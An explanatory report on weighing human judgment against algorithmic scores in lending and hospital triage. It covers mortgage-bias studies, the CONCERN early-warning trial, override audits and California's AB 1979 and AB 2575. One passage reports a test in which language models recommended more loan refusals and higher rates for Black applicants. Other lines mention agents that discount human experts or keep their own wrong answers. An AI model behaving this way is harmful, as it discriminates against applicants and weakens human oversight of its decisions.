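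The underwriter deserves the higher weight only if they learn something new, for example from bank statements or rent receipts. An underwriter who just rereads the thin file will also make larger errors. If those errors grow by the same factor of 2.2, the best weight stays at 0.31. Jansen and colleagues' car loan experiment is a reason for caution, because human underwriters did worst on the complex, risky loans.

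### Refusals that nobody tests

Suppose a lender earns $200 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses $1,000 on each default. It breaks even when one borrower in six defaults, so it refuses anyone with a higher estimated risk. Its model estimates a 20 percent risk for 100 applicants with little credit history, but their true risk is 10 percent. The lender refuses all of them and gives up an average profit of $80 on each, or $8,000. Because it makes no loans to this group, it gets no repayment data that could show the estimate is too high, and it refuses another 100 such applicants the next year.

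The opposite mistake, underestimating risk, tends to correct itself. If the model estimates a 10 percent risk of default and the true risk is 20 percent, the lender makes the loans, about 20 of every 100 borrowers default, and the next version of the model estimates a higher risk. The lender's records therefore reveal estimates that are too low but not those that are too high, so a group whose risk the model overestimates can be denied loans for years.

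Overrides can break this cycle. Suppose underwriters approve 20 of the 100 each year, and these 20 are typical of the group. About 2 will default, compared with the 4 that the model predicts. One year proves little, because there would be a 21 percent chance of 2 or fewer defaults even if the model were right. Over five years, the chance of 10 or fewer defaults in 100 loans would be below 1 percent. If the model were right, the lender would lose about $800 a year on these loans, a modest price for finding out whether it is missing $8,000.

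But good underwriters don't choose typical applicants. Suppose the group's true risk is 20 percent after all, and the underwriters pick out the 20 safest people, of whom only 1 defaults. These overrides are excellent, but a model that learns from them without knowing how the underwriters chose could estimate the whole group's risk at 5 percent. It would then approve the other 80, of whom 19 would default.

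The lender could avoid this by approving a few refused applicants at random, which requires no human judgment. The argument therefore supports testing refusals, and overrides are only one way to do that. Overrides are still valuable when underwriters can spot wrongful refusals, as the evaluators in Wang, Zhang and Lu's experiment did.

Refusals also affect applicants' future scores. Blattner and Nelson point out that people who can't get credit now will have less credit history later, so the disparity can sustain itself. To estimate the risk of refused mortgage applicants, they looked at how those people repaid other debts, such as car loans. A lender could do the same, but would learn little about people whom every lender had refused.

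### Loan officers' discretion

All three mechanisms assume that people would make fairer decisions than the model. Mortgage lending is a good test of this because lenders can overrule recommendations from software that cannot use an applicant's race or neighbourhood. The software comes from Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Housing Administration, government-backed bodies that buy or insure mortgages.

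*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) compared lenders' decisions with underwriting software's recommendations on nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019.

| Applicants | Lender refused | Software did not recommend approval |
|---|---|---|
| White | 8% | 5% |
| Black | 18% | 14% |
| Hispanic | 11% | 7% |
| Asian | 10% | 5% |

Most of the gap in refusal rates between Black and White applicants was already in the software's recommendations. If lenders had followed the software every time, they would have refused fewer people in every group, but the gap would still have been about 9 percentage points. Black applicants had credit scores about 40 points lower on average, along with lower incomes and larger loans relative to the value of the home. Software that ignores race still passes on disparities in these inputs, including any that come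 from past discrimination.

To isolate the lenders' contribution, Bhutta and colleagues compared applicants with the same software recommendation and similar credit scores, debts, incomes and loans. Black applicants were still 2 percentage points more likely to be refused than White applicants, and Hispanic and Asian applicants about 1 point more likely. A well-known study of lending in the early 1990s had found a gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants. The remaining gap appeared in overrides in both directions, with lenders more likely to refuse minority applicants whom the software had approved and to approve White applicants whom it had not.

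Even 2 points probably overstates lenders' bias. The software, which isn't given applicants' race, also recommended approval for Black applicants 1.5 points less often than for White applicants who looked the same in the researchers' data. It must have been using something the researchers lacked, such as cash savings. The stricter lenders were with White applicants, the larger their unexplained gaps tended to be, and the least strict lenders had gaps close to zero. This suggests that some lenders set high standards on factors missing from the researchers' data. The gap was also, if anything, larger at online lenders, where one would expect less human bias.

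Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu (2026), in *Temporal Focal Points and Economic Outcomes*, studied loan applications from 2018 to 2022. In the first week of each month, Black applicants' approval rate was 2.4 percentage points below that of similar White applicants with the same software recommendation. By the last week, the gap was about zero. Loan officers often have monthly targets, and the gap narrowed more for officers who had made few loans the month before. Black borrowers report more paperwork problems, which take effort to fix, so Giacoletti and colleagues think officers make that effort when they need the loan to meet a target.

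An earlier version of the research, *Using High-Frequency Evaluations to Estimate Discrimination*, attributed at least half of the approval gap to officers' subjective judgment. The 2026 version replaces it and puts more emphasis on incentives. Its data date an approval by when the loan closes but a refusal by when the lender refuses, so closing times can affect the measured approval rate. Suppose lenders approve 80 of 100 Black applicants and refuse 20, with 10 refusals in each half of the month. If paperwork delays mean that 30 of the approved loans close in the first half and 50 in the second, the measured rate rises from 75 to 83 percent with no change in lenders' decisions. Giacoletti and colleagues estimate that borrowers' own reasons for closing late explain less than half of the change, but processing delays could still account for some of the rest.

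Discretion may have done more harm at a bank in Peru. *Does Automatic Loan Approval Reduce Gender Bias in SME Lending?* (Arraiz, Bruhn and Ruiz-Ortega, 2026) covers 1,883 small businesses that applied for loans in 2012 and 2013. Each owner took a test of personality, intelligence and integrity. Those who scored above a threshold automatically got a loan offer, with the amount tied to their score. Loan officers assessed the rest, visited their businesses, and had more say over the amount.

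The researchers compared applicants just below the threshold with those just above it. Women below it were as likely as men to get an offer, but they were 18 percent less likely to take out a loan, and their loans were 61 percent smaller. Neither loan take-up nor loan size differed significantly between women and men above the threshold, and automatic approval did not lead to more defaults. Few businesses were near the threshold, so the study could have missed a modest gap above it. It is still decent evidence that officers' discretion put women at a disadvantage. Women had lower revenues than men on both sides of the threshold, and the researchers adjusted for this, so revenue probably doesn't explain the gap below it.

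Human bias can run in an unexpected direction. *Human-Algorithmic Bias*, a study of small personal loans, found that human evaluators favoured female applicants. Software can also be racially biased. Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* describes a test in which language models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White ones. An AI agent that reads a whole application could therefore reintroduce a bias that the older mortgage software was built to exclude.

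### Do reviewers correct a biased model?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. To measure the applicants' performance as employees, the researchers had them add up numbers for five minutes. To measure their reliability as borrowers, they lent each applicant 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and let them decide how much to return.

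Each professional then chose between two applicants, 12 times over. The screen listed the applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and score on a motivation questionnaire. The researchers paid the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done, and assigned them to one of three conditions:

- 460 had no AI
- 474 saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality
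- 477 saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans

The professionals knew which kind of AI they had and that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate, but they followed it just as much as the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. With the generic AI, they favoured men instead, and its grades also led to discrimination against Italian applicants.

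This happened even though the professionals gave the AI little weight. When it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Most would have earned more by always following the grades. Relying mostly on their own judgment therefore did not stop the biased model from affecting the outcome. The professionals' stated preferences for certain kinds of applicants affected their choices equally in all three conditions, so the AI neither reduced nor increased the influence of those preferences.

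Human judgment had little chance to help in this experiment. The professionals saw the same six characteristics as the AI and never met an applicant, so they could not discover a decisive fact that the AI lacked (a "broken leg"). They could have resisted the generic AI only by deliberately discounting the grades for gender and nationality. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for guidance on when to override the AI.

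Reviewers did better in a real lending experiment that gave them more information. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, ran a two-stage field experiment with a large Asian company that makes very small loans. They varied how much reviewers knew about applicants and whether reviewers saw explanations of the machine's predictions. Neither extensive information nor explanations alone let reviewers improve on the machine. With both, their decisions led to fewer defaults than the machine's own, and gender gaps shrank.

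Lu and Zhang think the combination prompted people to reconsider. An explanation drew evaluators' attention to one feature of the application, which they then connected with overlooked facts that could correct the machine's mistake. They could do this only if other facts were available, which may be why explanations alone had no effect. The study's design closely resembles that of Wang, Zhang and Lu, and the two studies share researchers, so they may not be independent evidence.

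### When does more weight narrow a disparity?

If a system combines the model's and the underwriter's risk estimates in a fixed weighted average, its bias is the same weighted average of their biases. Suppose the model overestimates default risk by 4 percentage points more for one group than for another. The table shows the combined bias for different underwriters. Negative values favour the first group.

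| Underwriter's bias | Combined bias at weight 0.3 | Combined bias at weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 6 points | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| −4 points | 1.6 | −0.8 |

If the underwriter and the model are biased in the same direction, giving the underwriter's judgment more weight narrows the disparity when the underwriter is less biased than the model and widens it when the underwriter is more biased. If they are biased in opposite directions, more weight reduces the disparity until the two biases cancel, then creates a disparity in the other direction. These effects don't depend on which of them is more accurate overall, so the weight that minimises error may not minimise bias.

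By this standard, the bank in Peru had good reason to give its loan officers less say. In American mortgages, following the software more closely would probably narrow the gap by at most 2 points and would not change the larger disparity in credit records. The care management program had a better case for more human judgment, but only if doctors had acted on illnesses that the score missed.

For people with thin records, it may be better to give the model the missing information. Bhutta and colleagues note that Fannie Mae's software has begun to consider rent payments, which it ignored in 2018 and 2019. Once the model includes rent payments, an underwriter's judgment no longer needs extra weight to account for them.

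Even when every override is correct, overrides can widen a disparity if some applicants get more attention than others. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 20 people in each of two equally large groups, and a phone call is enough to identify each mistake. If underwriters call 80 percent of the refused applicants in one group and 40 percent in the other, they will correctly reverse about 16 refusals in the first group and 8 in the second. Total mistakes fall from 40 to about 16, but the groups, which started with equal numbers of wrongful refusals, now have about 4 and 12.

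## Which designs protect useful human input?

Human judgment deserves extra weight only in some cases, so a hospital or lender needs a way to act on useful judgments without accepting every hunch. The evidence for the designs below ranges from a randomised trial covering more than 60,000 hospital stays to little more than sound reasoning, and each design has a drawback.

### Nurses' worry as an input

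One option is to build nurses' judgment into the model. The CONCERN early warning system, from researchers at Columbia University and partner hospitals, estimates how worried nurses are about a patient from how often they check and chart. Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021) explain in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* that hospitals set a minimum amount of charting, so a nurse who does more has probably noticed something. The model therefore counts how often nurses record vital signs and largely ignores the readings. It also looks for measurements at unusual hours, comments beside a reading, scheduled drugs that the nurse withheld, and notes that mention problems such as an abnormal mental state.

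A patient's oxygen reading may stay at a normal 95 percent all night only because the nurse keeps turning up the supplemental oxygen. A score based on vital signs would show nothing wrong. Nurses told the researchers that they typically add comments to oxygen readings to alert physicians to this, but other staff rarely look at them. CONCERN counts these comments, so what the nurse knows reaches the rest of the team without an extra form.

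*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that Nature Medicine published in April 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 74 wards and intensive care units in four American hospitals to use CONCERN or continue with usual care, 37 in each group. The trial ran for a year at each of two health systems between 2020 and 2022. On the CONCERN units, nurses and physicians saw a green, yellow or red icon in their patient list that updated hourly. Hospital rules about when to act were the same in both groups.

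| | CONCERN | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 33,024 | 27,869 |
| Died | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) |
| Developed sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) |
| Average stay | 158 hours | 173 hours |

After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that CONCERN lowered the risk of death by 36 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 22 to 47 percent. It lowered the risk of sepsis by 7.5 percent and raised the risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care by 25 percent. Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ significantly. The paper reports an 11.2 percent reduction in length of stay, but its averages imply 8.6 percent.

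This is strong evidence by the standards of hospital AI, but the true effect on deaths may be smaller. NEJM Journal Watch calculates from the raw death rates that CONCERN prevented one death for every 250 patients. By chance, the usual-care group had 12 intensive care units and the CONCERN group had 9, so the raw comparison is too favourable to CONCERN. The adjusted estimate implies one death prevented for about every 300 patients.

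The trial also counted only each patient's first serious event. If a patient was moved to intensive care unexpectedly and later died there, the analysis recorded a transfer, not a death. The adjusted figures imply about 100 fewer deaths than expected on the CONCERN units, but also about 100 more transfers. If a third of the additional transferred patients later died, the counting rule would account for about a third of the apparent reduction in deaths.

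Another uncertainty is whether nurses' worry was the important ingredient. The trial compared CONCERN with no CONCERN, so a similar icon based on vital signs might also have helped. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, compared the two kinds of data using the records of 63,285 intensive care patients. The models had to predict death or cardiac arrest 12 hours ahead:

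| Data used | Cases caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | 24% | 12% |
| Frequency of charting | 23% | 19% |
| Both | 28% | 26% |

Charting seems to add information, but two features of the study exaggerate how much. The vital-sign model was a standard score with fixed points, while the researchers fitted the other two models to the data. They also compared patients about to die or have a cardiac arrest with patients about to leave. Nurses check departing patients less often, whether or not they are worried about the others.

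Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* says the CONCERN tool detected deterioration nearly two days earlier than traditional methods. That figure comes from a statistical comparison in the 2021 paper, where a red CONCERN score was about as informative about an event 48 hours away as a high score on two vital-sign scales was about an event 6 hours away. The comparison doesn't mean that care teams typically got 42 hours of extra warning.

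CONCERN's signal depends on nurses choosing when to chart, so it weakens if they lose that choice or change their habits. If a hospital required hourly checks for everyone, the frequency of checks would no longer show which nurses were worried. Monitors that send readings straight to the record would have a similar effect, although Rossetti and colleagues expect nurses to write more comments instead and plan to adapt the model. Clinicians who tried an early version warned that nurses often enter data in batches later. A nurse with too many patients may be very worried but have no time to chart, so the icon could stay green on the most dangerous shifts. Nurses who learn what turns it red could also chart more to get a physician's attention.

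The main drawback is greater demand for intensive care beds. Peter Liu, who reviewed the trial for the clinicians' digest JournalFeed, thinks hospitals should increase intensive care capacity before adopting such a system. CONCERN also can't help at triage, because it shows no score during a patient's first 24 hours in hospital.

### Asking only where the model is stuck

CONCERN uses nurses' behaviour for every patient. The method that Alur and colleagues propose in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* asks the expert only about cases that the available models cannot tell apart. It works as follows:

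1. Choose the set of models that the hospital could realistically use, such as all small decision trees.
2. Sort past patients into groups within which none of these models can usefully predict the outcome.
3. In each group, check whether the expert's past judgments were related to the outcomes.
4. For a new patient, find the matching group. If the expert's judgments were informative there, ask the expert and convert the answer into a prediction using that group's past results. Otherwise, use the group's average outcome.

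The second step has an exact definition. If X is the patient's data and Y the outcome, a group S qualifies when every model f in the set satisfies

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

Covariance (Cov) measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and α is a small number, so the condition means that no model's predictions track the outcome within the group.

Alur and colleagues prove that using the expert's answers then reduces the average squared error by at least four times the squared covariance between those answers and the outcomes, apart from a small term that depends on α. Suppose a group has 100 patients, of whom 50 are seriously ill, and a physician is right about 40 of the 50 ill patients and 40 of the 50 others. No model can do better than predicting 50 percent for everyone, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. The covariance between the physician's answers and the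 outcomes is 0.40 − 0.50 × 0.50, or 0.15, so the guaranteed improvement is 4 × 0.15², or 0.09. Predicting 80 percent when the physician says "ill" and 20 percent otherwise gives an error of 0.16, which is exactly 0.09 lower.

The researchers tried the method on 500 chest X-rays, using eight leading models and three radiologists to detect a collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists were about as good as the models. But in 148 cases, nearly 30 percent of the total, all eight models answered "yes", so they could not separate the ill patients from the healthy ones. The published percentages imply these counts for that group:

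| | Missed, of 106 ill patients | Wrongly flagged, of 42 healthy patients | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight models | 0 | 42 | 42 |
| Radiologist 1 | 17 | 24 | 41 |
| Radiologist 2 | 29 | 22 | 51 |
| Radiologist 3 | 7 | 34 | 41 |

As Alur and colleagues emphasise, the radiologists recognised healthy patients whom every model got wrong. But letting the radiologists decide these cases would hardly have reduced the number of errors, and many of the new errors would have been missed illnesses. Their answers are more useful as one input to the decision. The average patient in this group had a 72 percent chance of a collapsed lung. The chance was 79 percent if the first radiologist said "yes" and 49 percent if that radiologist said "no". A "no" is therefore a good reason to order another test, but not to send the patient home.

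The three radiologists were scored against the majority vote of five others, who may share their habits, so the test could overstate their accuracy. It could also understate it, because they saw only the X-ray and could not use anything they might have noticed at the bedside.

In their related work on patients with bleeding in the gut, Alur and colleagues turned the same idea into rules for admission. For each of seven risk groups, a hospital could admit everyone, discharge everyone or ask the physician, which gives 3⁷, or 2,187, possible policies. These are the results of two of them on 724 patients:

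| Policy | Decisions automated | Patients needing care who were admitted | Other patients admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the physician except in the highest-risk group | 7.6% | 99.7% | 77.0% |
| Ask the physician in only one group | 86% | 97.4% | 53.6% |

The first policy has the same error rates as the physicians alone, because the physicians also admitted everyone in the highest-risk group. If 42 percent of the 724 patients needed care, as in the full sample, the second policy would avoid about 98 unnecessary admissions but send home about seven more patients who needed care. The researchers warn that it may be unsuitable for real triage, since guidelines call for a sensitivity of at least 99 percent. The results may also be slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose the policies using the same patients on whom they measured performance.

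This design saves experts' time, but it needs a large record of past judgments and outcomes, and the hospital must update the groups as patients and treatments change. It can also miss "broken legs". If physicians' judgments add nothing for 999 patients in a group but would save the thousandth, the average benefit will be close to zero and the system won't ask for their judgment. Physicians therefore need a way to speak up without being asked.

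### Recording the person's judgment first

A system can learn how good a person's judgment is only if it records that judgment before the model influences it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment with professional radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that people are also poor at combining their own judgment with a model's. A companion analysis, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, used 324 patient cases from Stanford's health system. Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did.

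The radiologists ignored the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own, and gave the AI too little weight. To see how these two mistakes interact, suppose 10 percent of patients have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies the odds by 9, raising the probability to 50 percent. The AI also reports 50 percent, based on the same shadow.

The AI has added nothing new, so the right answer is still 50 percent. A radiologist who treats the AI as independent multiplies the odds by 9 again and arrives at 90 percent. One who also gives the AI half its proper weight multiplies the odds by only 3, the square root of 9, and arrives at 75 percent, so the second mistake partly offsets the first. If the AI instead has separate evidence against the disease, the radiologist should divide the odds by 9, which returns the probability to 10 percent, but giving the AI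 half weight lowers it only to 25 percent. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore help in the second case and do harm in the first.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a separate experiment and in a new analysis of the radiologists' data. In both, people relied on their own first assessment even though the AI was often more accurate. They seemed to give the AI more weight the more accurate they believed it was, so telling staff its measured accuracy might help a little.

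In the latest version of their paper, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) conclude that unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is best to give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI assistance. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes a similar proposal by Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the experiment's researchers. Separate roles avoid the problem of combining judgments, but they also lose the benefit of combining them when the person and the AI each have part of the answer.

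Asking for the person's judgment before showing the AI's advice may not improve the final decision much. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which researchers secretly replaced some of an AI's advice with plausible but wrong advice. When radiologists saw the advice before deciding, it biased them in 65 of 180 altered cases (36.1 percent). When they gave their own reading first, they wrongly revised it in 61 of 180 (33.9 percent). If the cases are independent, the difference is compatible with anything from a 12-point advantage for judging first to an 8-point disadvantage. The two figures also measure slightly different things, because some radiologists who saw the advice first might have been wrong anyway.

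The stronger reason to record people's judgment before they see the model's estimate is that the organisation can use it later. An insurer that has an adjuster's independent estimates can combine them with the model's using the formula for the best weight, so the adjuster doesn't have to work out that weight. If the insurer also records the adjuster's final estimate, it can check whether seeing the model's figure tends to correct mistakes or create them.

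If an extra rating takes a triage nurse 15 seconds, a department that sees 200 patients a day would spend 50 minutes of nursing time a day on ratings. A hospital that mainly wants to measure accuracy could ask for the rating on a random tenth of patients, which would take five minutes. It should also skip the question when a patient obviously needs immediate treatment.

### Hiding labels from an AI agent

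An AI agent that combines opinions can also weight them wrongly, and its answer may depend on how each opinion is labeled or where it appears in the prompt. A reasonable safeguard is to remove the labels, run each case with the opinions in both orders, average the answers, and measure how much weight the human opinion gets.

For the damaged car, the agent sees estimates of $4,000 and $3,000 without learning which came from the adjuster. It answers $3,200 when they are shown in one order and $3,300 in the other, an average of $3,250. The insurer then raises the adjuster's figure from $4,000 to $4,400 and repeats both runs. If the average rises to $3,350, a $400 change has moved the answer by $100, so the agent gives the adjuster's figure a weight of 0.25. The insurer can compare this with the best weight from its old claims, which was 0.31 in the earlier example.

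Researchers have tested parts of this safeguard, but only in experiments designed to measure bias, not as a complete procedure in a hospital or lender. Feng and colleagues varied the order and included unlabelled sources, and Zhu and colleagues compared labelled with unlabelled answers. These results and those of Bo and colleagues suggest that hiding labels could have helped a lot with the older models that bet against human experts, but would do little about a model that simply keeps its own wrong answers.

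Removing a label can also remove useful information. An agent should give a specialist's opinion more weight than a student's if the specialist is usually right. Replacing "specialist" with an accurate track record would keep that information, but a wrong record could do more damage than the label. Labels are hard to hide in free text, because an agent can tell that a note about damp skin and laboured breathing came from someone who saw the patient.

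Measuring the weight takes four runs per case, two orders for each of two values, so an insurer might measure it on a sample of cases and repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions change. If the inputs are just two numbers, a formula is cheaper and its weights are already known. An agent makes more sense when the human input is a written observation.

### Easy overrides and an audit

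Even when a system combines its inputs well, people will sometimes see a reason to reject the result. A hospital can learn from these overrides if they are quick to make and recorded, and if staff aren't threatened with punishment for them. For example, a nurse might choose a new triage level and tap one of a few reasons, such as "appearance" or "medication", with the option to write more.

Suppose a hospital then audits a year of overrides. Nurses upgraded 300 patients who had a low score and downgraded 100 who had a high one. The hospital compares each group with patients who had the same score but whose level nurses left alone:

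| | Patients | Needed critical care | Same score, left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded | 300 | 45 (15%) | 3% |
| Downgraded | 100 | 10 (10%) | 10% |

The upgrades are very informative. Based on the score alone, the hospital would expect 9 of the 300 upgraded patients to need critical care, but 45 did. Although the other 85 percent did not, the group was at higher risk than patients the score rated urgent. The hospital should let upgrades take effect immediately, without a physician's approval.

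The nurses' downgrades show no sign of useful information, so the best estimate of their weight is zero, and the hospital could require a second opinion before a downgrade takes effect. But 100 patients are too few to be sure. With 10 cases in 100, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5 to 18 percent, so nurses might be identifying patients with half the usual risk. Pooling upgrades and downgrades in an audit would hide the difference between them.

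The comparison works only if the scores match. If "low" covers everyone with a predicted risk from 0 to 5 percent, nurses may mostly upgrade patients near the top of that range, whom the model had already scored as riskier. The hospital should compare patients with nearly the same predicted risk.

Treatment can bias the results in either direction. If 60 of the upgraded patients were heading for critical care and early antibiotics kept 15 of them out of it, the audit would count those 15 as false alarms, although they were the most valuable overrides. Rossetti and colleagues similarly note that a successful CONCERN warning can prevent the event it predicted. But an upgrade could also bring a patient to a physician who readily sends people to intensive care, which would make the nurse look more accurate than they were.

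Downgraded patients wait longer, which could make some of them worse. Suppose the nurses downgraded patients whose risk was 6 percent, compared with 10 percent for other patients, and the delay raised it to 10 percent. The audit would show no difference between the groups, even though the nurses had judged the risk correctly. One partial remedy is to have physicians judge how urgent each patient was from information available at arrival, without knowing the triage level or the later outcome. That takes expert time, and some of what the nurse saw may not be in the record.

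*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), a study of AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs, found a similar asymmetry in practice. Follow-up scans supported radiologists more often when they diagnosed a clot the AI had missed than when they rejected a clot it had reported. Disagreement with the AI fell sharply over time and then levelled off, which the study describes as consistent with either learning or automation bias. An audit could help distinguish the two by checking whether radiologists had stopped making incorrect overrides or correct ones.

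A high success rate doesn't always mean that an override system is working well. Suppose nurses who had to fill in a long form made only 100 upgrades a year, 25 of them for patients who needed critical care, and a shorter form raised these numbers to the 300 upgrades and 45 patients in the audit. The success rate would fall from 25 to 15 percent, but the 200 additional upgrades would include 20 patients who needed critical care. That is 10 percent, the same risk as for patients with a high score, so the shorter form would probably be worthwhile.

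The main objection to easy overrides is that they also let fatigue, favouritism and noise affect decisions. If tired nurses added another 300 upgrades roughly at random, 9 of those patients would need critical care. The new upgrades would be useless, but the overall rate would be 54 in 600, or 9 percent, which still looks good against 3 percent. Other patients would also wait longer. The loan officers in Zhejiang are a real example of the problem, since they made less profitable decisions when they shared a home province with the borrower or had fallen behind on their targets.

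An organisation can answer much of this objection by allowing overrides only where they have been shown to help. The hospital in the example would allow upgrades freely but not downgrades. A supplier could offer a slider only for customers about whom the model has little data, as the trade credit experiment suggests. A lender could show its staff the algorithm's reasons to help them make better overrides. Auditing decisions by time of day, or by whether the officer knows the borrower, could reveal where judgment gets worse. Training cases with deliberately misleading predictions would show which staff can recognise a bad score before any real patient is at risk.

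Such audits need to identify individuals to detect favouritism, which conflicts with the promise that overrides will go unpunished. A workable compromise might be to punish dishonesty but not honest mistakes, and to keep override records out of routine performance reviews. Staff may not believe the promise until they see managers keep it.

The limits also need regular review, because an updated model may fix the errors that justified an override or introduce new ones. An audit can't prove the value of an override that comes up only twice a year, such as Adam Hart's refusal to give fluids to a patient on dialysis. A hospital that restricts overrides therefore needs to give every nurse a quick way to stop a dangerous order and reach a physician.

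## What does the law give a person who disagrees with the system?

When a nurse disagrees with an alert, the law can help in three ways. It can require the hospital to let the nurse use their own judgment, forbid the hospital to punish an override, or prevent the software's developer from escaping liability on the grounds that the nurse didn't override the alert. A nurse can have one of these protections without the others. For example, a hospital can give nurses the final say and still discipline one whose override turns out badly.

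California's legislature passed all three duties in 2026, in two bills sponsored by the California Nurses Association. On 30 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979, which contains the duty to leave room for judgment, and vetoed AB 2575, which contained the other two. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions had pushed for nine AI bills and told Newsom that the outcome would affect their support for any presidential run. He signed seven and vetoed two, both of which concerned health care workers.

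### The duty to leave room for judgment

AB 1979 takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, which appears in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), requires hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when AI informs a patient's care. It also bars them from letting AI independently perform a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed staff. This ban is the firmer rule because it prevents a hospital from removing the licensed person altogether.

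The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) from May describes an earlier, stricter version of the bill, which would have required hospitals to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the system's output and that a professional exercised independent judgment when approving a decision. By July, the bill only required hospitals to take reasonable steps to preserve the ability to exercise that judgment, according to the board's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) for its August meeting. A nurse who accepts every recommendation without reading it still has that ability, even without ever using it.

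The softer wording has some justification, because no hospital can guarantee what a nurse thinks. But it also means a hospital might comply with just a written policy and a training session, even if nurses' judgment carries almost no weight in practice.

The law might not help a nurse in the position Melissa Beebe described, where overriding a sepsis alert requires a physician's approval. The hospital could argue that the physician is the licensed provider whose judgment the law preserves. Enforcement is also limited. State medical boards have jurisdiction over physicians who break the rule, and licensing boards can seek an injunction if a violation amounts to practising without a licence. But the new section sets no fine for a hospital whose nurses are afraid to override alerts.

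### The right to override without punishment

Assemblymember Liz Ortega, who wrote AB 2575, told Capitol Weekly (*AB 2575*) that health workers face a "double bind" because they get the blame if they follow a machine that is wrong and risk retaliation if they override it. The bill's final text (GovBuddy, *AB 2575*, 2026) would have prohibited employers from retaliating against a worker "based solely on" the worker overriding or relying on an AI system's output. Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care and follow their employer's written policies, except any policy that required them to defer to the system.

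Supporters argued that nurses catch errors before they reach patients. Sandy Reding, president of the California Nurses Association, says in National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* that employers want machines to overrule nurses and want nurses to stay quiet about it. The association's Carmen Comsti told Capitol Weekly that nurses have a professional duty to speak up when they think something would not benefit a patient. That duty gives them a stronger claim to protection than most employees who disagree with a system at work.

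Hospitals replied that the bill was unnecessary. *Urge Senators to Oppose Assembly Bill 2575* (2026), a set of talking points for hospitals, argues that clinicians already "hold full authority over care decisions". In *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), a letter to senators, a coalition of hospitals, physicians and health plans warned that the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override the system, and that employers could be liable for correcting a clinician's mistake through discipline or peer review.

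"Unrestrained" was an exaggeration. The June version, in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026), already applied only to retaliation based solely on overriding the system or relying on it, and did not change the standard of care. Amendments made after the letter also let employers present evidence of other reasons for discipline, such as a failure to meet that standard. A hospital could therefore still have disciplined a nurse for a careless override that hurt a patient.

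The hospitals had a better argument about protocols, since requiring a blood test after every sepsis alert can be sensible. AB 2575 would have stopped hospitals from relying on such a rule to discipline a nurse, as well as on a rule requiring nurses to give a large volume of fluid. A narrower bill could have let hospitals require cheap, low-risk checks while protecting nurses who refuse a dangerous treatment.

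Newsom gave a different objection in his veto message, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). He said that the bill would have the state's Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards, which are beyond that office's expertise. The bill tried to avoid this by stating that the commissioner didn't have to decide whether a worker had met those standards. Labor officials often judge whether an employer's stated reason is genuine without judging whether it is right.

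Still, the governor had a point. When an override turns out to be wrong, the hospital can say it is disciplining the nurse for failing to recognise sepsis. To tell whether this is a pretext, the commissioner would need some idea of what a competent nurse would have noticed. The legislature could solve this by having the nursing board advise the commissioner, a smaller change than dropping the protection.

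California already prohibits hospitals from retaliating against staff who complain about the quality of care. National Nurses United therefore went too far when it said, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service, that the veto gives hospitals "a green light to discipline nurses who override unsafe artificial intelligence". But overriding a system is different from complaining about care, and a nurse with only a few minutes to decide may not know whether the existing law covers an override.

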